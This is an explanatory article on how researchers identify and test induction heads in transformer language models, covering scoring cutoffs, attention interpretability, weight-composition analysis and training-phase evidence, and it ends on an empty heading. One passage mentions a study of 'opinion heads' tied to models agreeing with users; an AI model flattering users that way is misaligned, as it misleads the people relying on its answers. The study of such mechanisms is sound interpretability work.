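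For the copying score, Olsson and colleagues ran the model on 25 distinct random tokens. They calculated the direct effect on the logits of the vector that a head adds to the residual stream, ignoring later layers. After subtracting the average logit and setting negative values to zero, they divided the increase for the attended token by the total increase for all tokens in the sample. They then rescaled the ratio to run from −1 to 1.

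Heads that match prefixes are also more likely to copy, especially those with the highest prefix-matching scores. But in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores. These heads attend where an induction head would but make the attended token less likely, so someone looking only at a plot of their attention would mistake them for induction heads.

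### Where researchers draw the line

Olsson and colleagues describe the scores as a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance, so later researchers have had to choose a cutoff. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) studied 12-layer models with 127 million parameters. They used 16 sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and called a head an induction head if its prefix-matching score exceeded 0.3. They called a head a previous-token head if its average attention to the preceding position exceeded 0.5. An untrained model scores about 0.006 on prefix matching, so a head is very unlikely to reach 0.3 by accident. In a model trained on 100 million words of English, they identified four induction heads and two previous-token heads among 144 heads.

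A cutoff like 0.3 means little without the details of the test. The induction head in the first row of the table scores 0.97 on a three-token sequence, but with 128 tokens and the same match strength it would score only about 0.44, because the softmax spreads attention over many more positions. The number of repeats also affects the score. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times and described their score as an average over all the attention weights from a token to the relevant positions in earlier repeats. Taken literally, that average can't exceed 0.5 even for a perfect head, because each token's attention weights sum to 1 and tokens in the second, third and fourth copies have one, two and three relevant positions respectively.

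Ranking heads by score avoids the need to choose a cutoff score. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* takes the k heads with the highest scores, and Doan and colleagues take the top 3 per cent, or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. But a ranking always returns some heads, even for a model with no induction heads.

Researchers also disagree about whether to use the copying score. Doan and colleagues leave it out, arguing that copying is spread across nearly all heads and so doesn't separate induction heads cleanly from the rest. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) requires high scores on both prefix matching and copying. It uses this test to check whether ten "opinion heads", which it connects with models agreeing with their users, are induction heads, and concludes that they are not. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only 7 of the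 1,024 heads were above the 95th percentile on both measures. About 51 heads pass each cutoff, so two or three would pass both by chance if the scores were unrelated. Most of the heads with high prefix-matching scores failed on copying. Two closely related models of the same size have 7 induction heads by one rule and 31 by another, so counts from different papers are hardly comparable.

### From random text back to ordinary text

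Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to public models in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He used a long Harry Potter prompt in which the first paragraph appears again. In one head of GPT-2 XL and one of GPT-Neo-2.7B, almost every token in the repeated paragraph attended to the token after its counterpart in the original. This shows that the behaviour seen on random tokens also occurs on repeated English text.

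Induction heads can look unremarkable on ordinary text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) scores heads by how far they depart from an average prediction at individual occurrences. On natural text, the induction heads scored in the bottom third of the network. On repeated text, the scores of four of them rose by between 0.48 and 0.64, the largest increases of any heads. The paper attributes this to how rarely natural text contains the repetition these heads respond to.

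A head can therefore have a low average on prose and a high score on random text. The random test measures what a head does when repetition is the only structure available, while the average on prose depends largely on how often the text contains repetition the head can use. Neither score measures what the head does when nothing repeats. Some heads that pass the random test also respond to looser similarities, such as that between a word and its translation, which a test on random tokens cannot detect.

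An attention sink can distort the comparison between ordinary and random text. Olsson and colleagues put a start marker before their test sequences because, without one, some heads that matched prefixes on real text scored anomalously low on random tokens.

### Is an attention pattern an explanation?

Before anyone had described induction heads, researchers were arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's output. The argument concerned simpler models than transformers. These typically used a recurrent network to process the tokens in order, then a single attention layer to weight the tokens and classify the text, for example as a positive or negative film review. The weights seemed to show which words had decided the result.

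Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading by comparing attention weights with two other measures of a token's importance. One used gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input, and the other was the change in the output after removing a token. These two measures agreed well with each other but only weakly with attention. Jain and Wallace then shuffled the attention weights of trained models, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would leave the prediction nearly the same. They often found such weights, and concluded that the original ones could not be the reason for the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, also manipulated the attention weights of trained classifiers, but concluded more mildly that attention "noisily predicts" how much a part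 of the input matters and that gradients often predict it better.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first of Jain and Wallace's tests but objected to the second. Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. A trained model computes its attention weights using parameters it learned together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may offer *an* explanation without being the only one. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, and the model reduces them to one number, so we would expect many different weightings to give the same number.

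They proposed four tests of their own. The simplest gave every token equal weight. This made almost no difference on two sets of news articles, so those datasets could not be used to judge attention either way. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to find out how much attention varies without an adversary. It varied a lot for one of the two classes in the diabetes records, which makes Jain and Wallace's alternatives there less impressive.

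For the third test, they trained a model to make predictions similar to the original's using very different weights. They found such models, but the weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. For the fourth, they gave fixed weights to a simple classifier that looks at each word separately and checked how much the weights helped. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure classification accuracy, with 1 being perfect.

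| Weights given to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On both film-review datasets, the adversarial weights performed worse than equal weights, and the original weights performed better. The original weights therefore seem to carry information about the words that the adversarial weights lack. On the anaemia records, however, both sets worked equally well. A later summary, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), concluded that the debate had not settled whether attention is interpretable.

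Both sides were asking whether the tokens with the most attention are the ones that matter to the output. Elhage and colleagues answer that, for an induction head, these tokens do matter, but so do others. They found that they could explain a fair number of a model's predictions by saying that an induction head attended to an earlier token and predicted that it would recur. The attention pattern is very informative in this sense, but it doesn't show the reason for the attention, which lies in a different token.

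The text "start, A, B, C, A" illustrates the omission. At the last A, the basic circuit gives B 0.97 of the attention and gives the first A and C 0.007 each, so the first A and C look equally unimportant on the plot. But if C is deleted, the head still attends to B, with a weight of 0.98. If the first A is deleted, the match disappears and every remaining position gets 0.25.

Gradients can miss the first A as well. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so small changes in a score hardly move the weights. A weight of 0.97 changes about a tenth as fast with its score as a weight of 0.5. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient-based method could therefore assign little importance to the token before the attended one, although the match depends on it. This gives some reason to doubt gradients as a standard for judging attention, at least in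 transformers. Removing the token, the other measure that Jain and Wallace used, would have detected this dependence.

According to Elhage and colleagues, attention patterns are easy to interpret when heads act in isolation but can mislead when one head's output feeds another. For example, a previous-token head's plot doesn't show that an induction head relies on it. The induction head's plot doesn't show this either, because an attention score is a single number that, according to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, conceals how the two tokens interact. Yet an induction head can depend almost entirely on previous-token heads. When Fittschen and colleagues removed both previous-token heads from their English-trained model, the prefix-matching score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

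## Evidence from the weights

An attention plot shows what a head did on one text. Because a head's weights are the same for every text, researchers can check the previous-token design by multiplying weight matrices, without running the model.

The difficulty is the size of the result. Let W_E be the matrix that turns tokens into embeddings, and W_U the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. Then

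M = W_U W_OV W_E

gives, for every pair of tokens, the amount by which attending to one changes the logit of the other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, M has 2.5 billion entries for each head. Elhage and colleagues searched such tables for large entries, but to test their theory of induction heads they reduced each head to a few summary numbers.

### How strongly one head feeds another

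They measured composition with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For an earlier head 1 and a later head 2,

K-composition = ‖W_QK(2) W_OV(1)‖ / (‖W_QK(2)‖ ‖W_OV(1)‖)

Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK(2), and V-composition uses W_OV(2) instead. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. For example, if the residual stream consists of only two numbers and an earlier head writes only to the first, a later head whose keys depend only on the first number has a ratio of 1. The ratio is 0 if its keys depend only on the second number, and 0.71 if they depend equally on both.

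Unrelated matrices also score above zero, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. Wang (2026) later proved in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that the squared score of two randomly oriented matrices averages exactly 1/d, where d is the length of the residual-stream vector. In GPT-2 small, d is 768, so the chance score is about 0.036.

The published diagram of the two-layer model showed only K-composition, all of it from a single first-layer head. That head attended mostly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two places back. The second-layer heads it fed were the induction heads. Most other heads did not seem to compose, so one could treat them as a collection of skip-trigrams.

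### The correction

The diagram was wrong because of a bug, found after publication, in a library the team had written to speed up calculations with these matrices. The library reordered matrix products. AB and BA have the same trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries) and the same nonzero eigenvalues, but their Frobenius norms can differ. For example, if A has a single 1 in its top right corner and B has a single 1 in its top left corner, with zeros elsewhere, then AB is all zeros and has norm 0, while BA equals A and has norm 1.

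The team meant to compute the norm of W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V, where W_Q and W_K come from the later head and W_O and W_V from the earlier one. The library instead computed the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ, or of another reordering. Read from right to left, this faulty product takes the directions that the later head's query reads and passes them through the earlier head to the later head's key. Its norm measures how much reaches the key. In an induction circuit, a lot should, because the query and the key both encode a token's identity. The faulty measure therefore responded strongly to induction circuits and filtered out most other composition.

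In the corrected figure, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as it was in the original. The corrected figure also shows more composition, mainly between two of the induction heads and a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

The bug affected only this diagram, so the attention patterns on random tokens are still valid, and so is the central claim that induction heads get their keys from a previous-token head. The claim that this is the only significant composition in the model did change. For two of the heads, the minimal circuit leaves out an input. Elhage and colleagues consider this consistent with their remark that other two-layer models develop a head attending slightly further back, presumably so that induction heads can match more than one token. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) offers some support for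 this by comparing the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. The features most associated with one head respond when at least two preceding tokens match, while the other head mostly matches shorter stretches.

A composition score can't show what the two heads in the toy model use their extra input for. Finding out requires an intervention such as causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis about parts of a model's computation by replacing them.

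### How far to trust the score

The composition score has weaknesses even when it is calculated correctly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, repeated the measurement on a public two-layer attention-only model, taking its top two previous-token heads and top two induction heads. Their own measure, which counts how many directions two heads share and ignores how strongly the heads use them, was large only for the two pairs that matched a previous-token head with the top induction head. The composition score was large for only one of those pairs and relatively high for many other pairs of heads.

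They attribute this to the score's weighting, which lets a few directions that the heads use strongly outweigh the rest. Routine preprocessing of the weights also changes the score substantially. But ignoring strength discards information too, since a direction that a head barely reads then counts as much as one that dominates its keys. In GPT-2 small, the two measures agree well across all pairs of heads, but they barely agree on the pairs in the top 3 per cent by either measure, which are the ones a researcher would examine.

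Scoring above a random baseline also doesn't make a pair of heads unusual in a trained model. In GPT-2 small, Wang found that 55 per cent of head pairs were significantly above chance on K-composition and another 34 per cent significantly below. To find the exceptional pairs, Wang compared each with others of the same type and the same separation in layers. The same previous-token head in layer 4 had the strongest K-composition into each of the model's five known induction heads. This is good evidence that the toy model's wiring recurs in a model with MLPs, because Wang calculated the scores for every pair of heads without targeting any particular behaviour.

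Wang also sorted the heads into groups by their connections. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, and replacing its outputs with their averages removed 94.7 per cent of the model's copying on repeated random tokens. Doing this to the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 per cent, and doing it to random groups matched for size and layer removed a median of 1.9 per cent. The group is a fifth of all the heads in the model, so it is too large to describe a circuit precisely, but the result suggests that the weights can be used to find contributing heads that a prefix-matching score misses.

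### The eigenvalue test for copying and matching

Many kinds of computation can produce a large composition score. For induction, the connection has to match identical tokens and the OV circuit has to copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. If M is the OV table described above and λ is positive, then v is a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. The combination might be as broad as all plural words or as narrow as one word with different capitalisations.

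With only two tokens, A and B, M is a 2-by-2 matrix. Here are three invented examples:

| Head | Attending to A changes the logits of A, B by | Attending to B changes the logits of A, B by | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | +2, +1 | +1, +2 | 3 and 1 |
| Swaps | +1, +2 | +2, +1 | 3 and −1 |
| Copies only on average | −1, +2 | −3, +4 | 2 and 1 |

Both eigenvalues are positive in the copying head, where each token raises its own logit most, but one is negative in the swapping head, where each token raises the other's logit more. A large random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had eigenvalues positive enough to count as significantly copying, which agreed with their direct inspection of the tables.

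The test for matching is the same, but applied to W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV(prev) W_E, the key-shift term written out for every pair of tokens. Positive eigenvalues mean combinations of tokens tend to match themselves. When Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads of the two-layer model by how positive their eigenvalues were on each test, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both were high. The calculation takes little compute because reordering a product preserves its nonzero eigenvalues, so they can be computed from a 64-by-64 matrix instead of one with 2.5 billion entries. The library's error came from applying this shortcut to norms.

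The third row of the table shows why the test isn't conclusive. Both eigenvalues are positive, yet attending to A lowers A's logit. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here are the effects of each token on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying only on average, and Elhage and colleagues call them strong evidence but not proof. They also examined the diagonal itself and counted how often a token raises its own logit more than any other. These measures gave similar results, but none seemed to them a fully robust definition of copying, partly because copying is a loose idea. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying the words themselves.

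A more direct test of matching checks whether a token's own copy gets the highest score. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) applies this test to the combined path through both heads, and also measures how closely the directions the first head writes align with those the second head reads. Both measures rose sharply when the model learned to generalise to unfamiliar sequences.

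### Is the test circular?

Elhage and colleagues chose these heads for their unusually large K-composition, then checked for positive eigenvalues in the matrix that K-composition creates. They acknowledged that this might be circular, but argued that a large composition score is no reason to expect positive eigenvalues in that matrix, and even less reason to expect them in the OV circuits.

The correction makes the objection a little stronger than they allowed, because the faulty score was specially sensitive to induction circuits. But the score uses a norm, which is the same for a matrix and its negative. A head that systematically attended away from matching tokens would have scored just as high as one that attended to them, so selecting heads by this score couldn't have produced the positive signs. It is also hard to see how the selection could have produced copying in the OV circuits,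 since the induction heads' W_O and W_V don't appear in the K-composition formula.

### Do chains of heads matter?

The diagram showed no significant V-composition, in which a second-layer head passes on what a first-layer head has written. However, a model has many possible two-head chains, which might matter together even if each is weak. Elhage and colleagues measured their combined effect with a method they call term-importance analysis. The method requires text because it measures the model's prediction loss, but its purpose is to check whether one can ignore these chains when interpreting the weights.

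The method runs the model several times on the same text:

1. The first run records every head's attention pattern. All later runs use these patterns.
2. The second run saves each head's output but adds nothing to the residual stream. The predictions use only the current token's embedding, and each saved output is what the head writes when it reads embeddings alone.
3. The third run adds those saved outputs to the residual stream. The fall in loss from the second run measures what heads contribute individually.
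4. During the third run, the second-layer heads read a residual stream that includes the first layer's outputs, and the method saves what they write. The fourth run adds these new outputs, and any further fall in loss comes from V-composition.

The last step made little difference in the two-layer model. Most of the benefit came from individual heads, particularly those in the second layer. V-composition can therefore be left out of an account of this model, though Elhage and colleagues think it may matter more in larger ones. The result doesn't show that Q- or K-composition is unimportant, because the recorded attention patterns already include their effects.

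### Where weights become harder to read

These tests work best in small attention-only models. In a standard transformer, MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters and apply a nonlinear function between their input and output matrices. Multiplying matrices can still reveal a direct connection between two heads, but not one that passes through an MLP.

Normalisation is a smaller obstacle. Most of it is a fixed linear operation that researchers can merge into the neighbouring weights, except for the division by each vector's spread, which varies by position. That division rescales every path into a layer by the same factor, so it complicates comparisons only between paths through different layers.

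Rotary encoding affects the QK circuit directly. It puts a rotation R_τ, which depends on the distance τ between the two positions, between the query and key weights:

W_QK(τ) = W_Qᵀ R_τ W_K

With rotary position embeddings, the QK matrix is different for every distance between tokens, and an induction head may have to match tokens at almost any distance. Wang looked for the directions in the residual stream that carry positional information. GPT-2's could be read from its position vectors, but the rotary Pythia models have no such vectors, so Wang estimated their directions by running random tokens through them. Deleting two of these directions removed 82 to 96 per cent of copying in six models. In the Pythia models it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats, close to the loss from guessing every token at random, so the Pythia result is weak evidence about induction in particular.

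As Wang points out, the weights of any model show which heads could communicate but not whether they do so on a given text.

### When one behaviour spans several heads

All the tests so far assume that the head is the natural unit, but a layer might spread one computation over several heads. Weight decomposition avoids this assumption by splitting a layer's matrices into pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction.

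In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) decomposed the weights of a toy model with two layers and one head in each. The model saw a special token somewhere in a sequence and again at the end, and had to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. It found one piece in each query and key matrix and one in the first layer's value matrix, but 11 in the second layer's value matrix, which has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens. The result is encouraging, but the task was easy because the token to match was always the same. A single query piece and a single key piece could recognise it, whereas a real induction head has to match thousands of different tokens.

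Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, scaled the approach up to a small language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. Their method learns pieces that, together with a small remainder, add up to the original matrices. It also learns to predict which pieces the model needs at each token, and trains the rest to be removable in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. The model's 24 weight matrices yielded 9,972 pieces in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token.

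The decomposition is only approximate. With only the pieces identified as needed, the model predicts about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. A long enough search can also find combinations of the supposedly unneeded pieces that severely damage the output.

In the second attention layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use. None was confined to a single head, and most had some weight in all six. They treat this as weak evidence, since the method lets a piece span the whole layer by default. To find out what the pieces do together, they wrote each head's attention score as a sum over pairs:

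score(i, j) = sum over pairs (c, c′) of (x_i · v_c)(u_cᵀ R_τ u_c′)(v_c′ · x_j)

Here query piece c reads the direction v_c from the residual stream and writes u_c into that head's query, while key piece c′ reads v_c′ and writes u_c′ into the head's key. The middle factor depends only on the weights and gives the strength of the pair at each distance.

The layer has an ordinary previous-token head, which puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the preceding token. The query piece and key piece behind this behaviour interacted most strongly at short distances in several heads, not just that one. The model needed the query piece at 96.7 per cent of tokens and the key piece at 99.8 per cent. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.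 The heads seemed to read from mostly different parts of the residual stream, although the differences from random matrices were slight. Reading from different parts might let the layer carry forward more about recent tokens than one head could.

One behaviour, however, happens almost entirely in two of the six heads. A query piece that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" pairs with key pieces for "it" and "there" to detect phrases like "there is".

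If previous-token attention is often shared like this, a composition score between one previous-token head and one induction head measures only part of what the induction head receives. Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace pieces from one attention layer to another, so they haven't shown this for induction.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, question how well the Bushnaq method scales. They gave a language model five text examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy. With the Bushnaq method, accuracy was 20 per cent on a matrix from Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent on one from Qwen-3-8B. With their own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the analysed model's activations, accuracy was 62 and 57 per cent.

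They also applied it to all of GPT-2 small, including one of its layer-5 induction heads. In that head, they found a query piece that is active on names and a key piece that is active on tokens following names. Removing the pair suppressed the head's induction pattern. However, the induction rule requires distinguishing the token that followed John from the token that followed Mary, and the pair can't do this by itself because the key piece represents only "token following a name".

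## Evidence from training runs

A finished model's weights show how its heads connect, but not what those heads added to the model's abilities. Olsson and colleagues therefore followed 34 transformers through training and checked whether in-context learning improved when induction heads formed. Later researchers intervened during training by changing the data or holding parts of the circuit fixed.

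### The phase change

The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in units called nats. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss late in a text with the loss near its start:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

The losses at positions 50 and 500 are both averages over many texts. The score is negative when context helps, but the drop is usually quoted as a positive number. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The first 50 tokens are usually enough for a model to identify the language and kind of document, so the score leaves out most of the resulting improvement in prediction.

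In models with more than one layer, the drop was under 0.15 nats early in training. It grew to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, then stayed there. For the largest models, this window was 1 or 2 per cent of the run. Induction heads, identified by their prefix-matching scores, formed in the same window. The final level hardly depended on model size, which is odd because larger models do better at most things.

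The choice of positions 50 and 500 doesn't explain the jump. Before the window, the loss stopped improving at around the 50th token, and afterwards it kept falling later in the text. The change also appears as a small bump in the overall training loss, which averages over many thousands of tokens. The bump is the only point in training where the loss curve gets steeper. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never acquired much in-context learning.

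The models' errors changed too. In the Harry Potter paragraph, they became better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", where the induction rule wrongly favours "Dursley".

### The majority hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads perform most of the in-context learning in large transformers. Literal copying could hardly account for that much, so their hypothesis includes a looser rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], in which A\* and B\* resemble A and B. In a translation, A\* might be a French word and A its English equivalent.

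Over 75 per cent of a model's final in-context learning appears in the window when induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues give several reasons for caution about crediting the heads with all of it. For the large models, they had only about 15 snapshots of training, so the formation of the heads and the improvement in in-context learning could seem simultaneous without being so. Something else might also cause both. For example, models might be learning at this point to compose layers in general, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible.

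Although the score stays constant after the window, the mechanism behind it may change. The loss at token 50 keeps improving, and a drop of 0.4 nats from a lower starting point is probably harder to achieve, so other mechanisms may contribute more as training goes on. The case for induction heads is therefore stronger at the jump than at the end of training. The 34 models are also not fully independent evidence, because Olsson and colleagues trained them all on the same tokens in the same order, except in a few experiments with a different dataset.

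### Induction in one layer

To go beyond coincidence, they changed the architecture. An induction head needs keys that depend on the token before the attended one, which ordinarily requires an earlier layer. Their "smeared key" models provide this directly by mixing each key with its predecessor:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learns its own number α, and the logistic function σ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key.

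The four-token example from earlier shows why one layer should now be enough, since a single head can become an induction head by learning a low α. The text is "start, A, B, C, A", the match strength is 5, and each original key encodes the position's own token. If σ(α) is 1, the keys are unchanged and the last A attends to copies of A. At 0.5, B and both As each score 2.5 and get 0.32 of the attention. At 0.1, B scores 4.5 and the As only 0.5, so B gets 0.94.

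If induction heads are the main mechanism, the phase change should now happen in one-layer models, and perhaps earlier in deeper ones. If they are only one of several major causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. In the experiment, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than before.

This result counts against composition in general as the cause, at least in small models, because a one-layer model has no second attention layer to compose with. It is less decisive about induction heads in particular, because smeared keys help any head that needs to know what came before a token, such as one that looks for names after titles, and those heads might also contribute. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement, and that bigger models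 may use others as well. Still, the experiment tests whether the formation of induction heads produces the ability. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model can't show this, only that the finished model needs the head.

### Changing the training data

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, kept the architecture and changed the data. They used Pythia models, a public family with published training data and snapshots, at sizes from 14 to 160 million parameters. For each training sample z in the period when induction heads form, they estimated how a head's score f would change if that sample counted slightly more:

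influence(z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the sample and ∇f is the gradient of the head's score, both with respect to the head's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The influence is large when learning from the sample would raise the head's score.

They then retrained the models, either ignoring or duplicating the most influential samples, which made up at most 10 per cent of the total. Ignoring these samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same to random samples had little effect. The in-context learning score changed along with the heads in both cases.

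Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence, though they concede that hidden confounders are possible. Repetition is an obvious candidate, since the most influential samples included XML, LaTeX, database rows and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". A model trained without them has less opportunity to learn to use repeated text by any mechanism, so its in-context learning might suffer even if induction heads weren't responsible.

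Changing the data affected when the heads formed more than whether they did, since the models eventually reached similar scores. Influential samples were spread evenly through training, and induction heads continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples in the window. The jump therefore doesn't seem to depend on any special data arriving then.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends largely on two settings: the batch size B, which is the number of texts in each weight update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens in each text. Their fitted formula is

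tokens before induction heads form ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

The formula's predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed results in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. With texts of 1,024 tokens, it predicts that induction heads form after about 46 million tokens for a batch size of 16 and about 400 million for a batch size of 512. Model size made no significant difference, which may be why models of such different sizes changed at the same time in the original study. That study's window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens probably resulted from its training settings.

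The formula also works on a run it wasn't fitted to. Fittschen and colleagues used batches of 8 texts with 2,048 tokens each, and for batches of that size the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 39 million tokens. Their randomly initialised model formed them between about 21 and 42 million tokens.

Induction heads also need training data in which the induction rule improves prediction. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial texts with English word-pair statistics, varying how often a token recurred and how often the same token followed it as before. When 10 per cent of tokens were repeats, heads formed if the same token followed 30 per cent of the time, but not if it did so 20 per cent of the time. When it did so only 10 per cent of the time, heads never formed, even when 90 per cent of tokens were repeats. On ordinary English, models that saw only 16 tokens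 at a time formed no induction heads.

### Why the heads appear suddenly

It is still unclear from this why steady training on fairly uniform data should produce a sudden change. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, proposed that the circuit has several parts that are of little use until the others work. A simplified version of their toy model shows the effect. Suppose training must find three numbers, a, b and c, whose product is 1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². It changes a at the rate

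bc(1 − abc)

When a, b and c are all 0.1, this rate is 0.01, and it rises to 0.22 once they reach 0.5. The loss therefore stays on a plateau for a long time and then drops quickly. But if b and c are 1 from the start, a starts growing at a rate of 0.9 and approaches its target with no plateau.

One experiment trained two-layer attention-only models to match handwritten characters with labels. Each training sequence contained two characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give the matching label. Labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help. The models first learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which was right half the time. After a plateau, their accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

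Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while "clamping" parts of the circuit, which means holding their activations at the correct values from the first step:

| Parts held fixed | Left for the model to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| none | everything | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| attention to the previous token | everything else | much the same |
| the whole first layer | matching and copying | sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
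| copying | first layer and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| first layer and copying | matching | closer to a smooth curve |
| first layer and matching | copying | smooth curve |

Researchers identified three interacting parts from these runs: the first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second layer matches query to key, and the label is then copied to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly studied the matching and assumed that copying was easy to learn.

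Changing the data supported this division. Adding more kinds of character slowed learning of the match but not the copying, while adding more kinds of label slowed the copying but not the match. Both changes delayed the jump in the complete model. A model could still learn the task with only one of its eight second-layer heads working, whichever head that was, but it took longer. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up training even though the finished model doesn't need them. These are small models doing an image-matching task, and nobody has clamped a language model in this way.

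Muşat and colleagues worked out the order in which the parts appear. They proved that, under idealised conditions, training changes their simplified two-layer model in only 19 independent ways, however many weights it has. Just three of the 19 grow large, corresponding to previous-token attention, matching and output. For a context of N item-label pairs, they then proved that these emerge in a fixed order:

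| Part | Order | Training time grows as |
|---|---|---|
| output of the retrieved label | first | N |
| match between query and key | second | N² |
| attention to the previous token | third | N² |

The induction head depends on the previous-token head, but its parts can start to learn before that head forms, because even untrained attention carries some information by averaging everything before it. With ten pairs, the final position averages 21 vectors, one of which is the correct label, so the output can start to learn from that weak signal. Untrained attention at each label likewise includes a little of every earlier item. An item's share is largest at the label just after it and shrinks at later labels, as the average takes in more positions. The match can start to learn from this difference. Training then strongly pushes the first layer to attend to the right item, and it quickly does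 so.

The proof is consistent with the clamping result that supplying perfect previous-token attention leaves the loss curve much the same. However, the proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every update uses the entire data distribution. The timing results also assume that only the three quantities can change and that all inputs are perpendicular.

The theory also implies that doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long. But in language, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues implies that doubling the context size cuts the number of updates by about a third. They discuss a similar conflict between their results and a study that used a simple recall task. They suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but in ordinary text also provides more tokens per update and more repeated pairs to learn from. This may also explain the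 conflict here.

### Several jumps in a related task

These experiments all use tasks in which the answer appears somewhere in the context, but few-shot prompts often don't contain the answer. For example, the answer to "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →" is Tokyo, which doesn't appear in the prompt. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a small version of this problem in *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*. Each item had a different label under each of three tasks, and the model had to infer the current task from four examples that didn't include the item it had to label.

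Accuracy rose in three jumps, each with a different attention pattern:

1. At 30 to 40 per cent, both layers attended only to the final item. The model knew the item's possible labels but could not tell which task applied.
2. At about 75 per cent, the first layer attended to the labels in the examples and ignored which items they belonged to.
3. At 100 per cent, the first layer joined each item to its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer attended to the joined pairs.

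The labels alone help rule out wrong answers. Suppose there are two tasks, and each task gives every item a different label. If one of the final item's two possible labels already belongs to another item in the examples, the other must be correct.

The original phase change could therefore be one of several, with the others hidden in the average. When Minegishi and colleagues gave their model several heads per layer, its accuracy rose more smoothly because different heads specialised in parallel, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. This matters for the majority hypothesis because a single bump in the loss is weak evidence that only one important mechanism formed, and others could have formed later while the curve was smooth.

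### Does more induction make a better learner?

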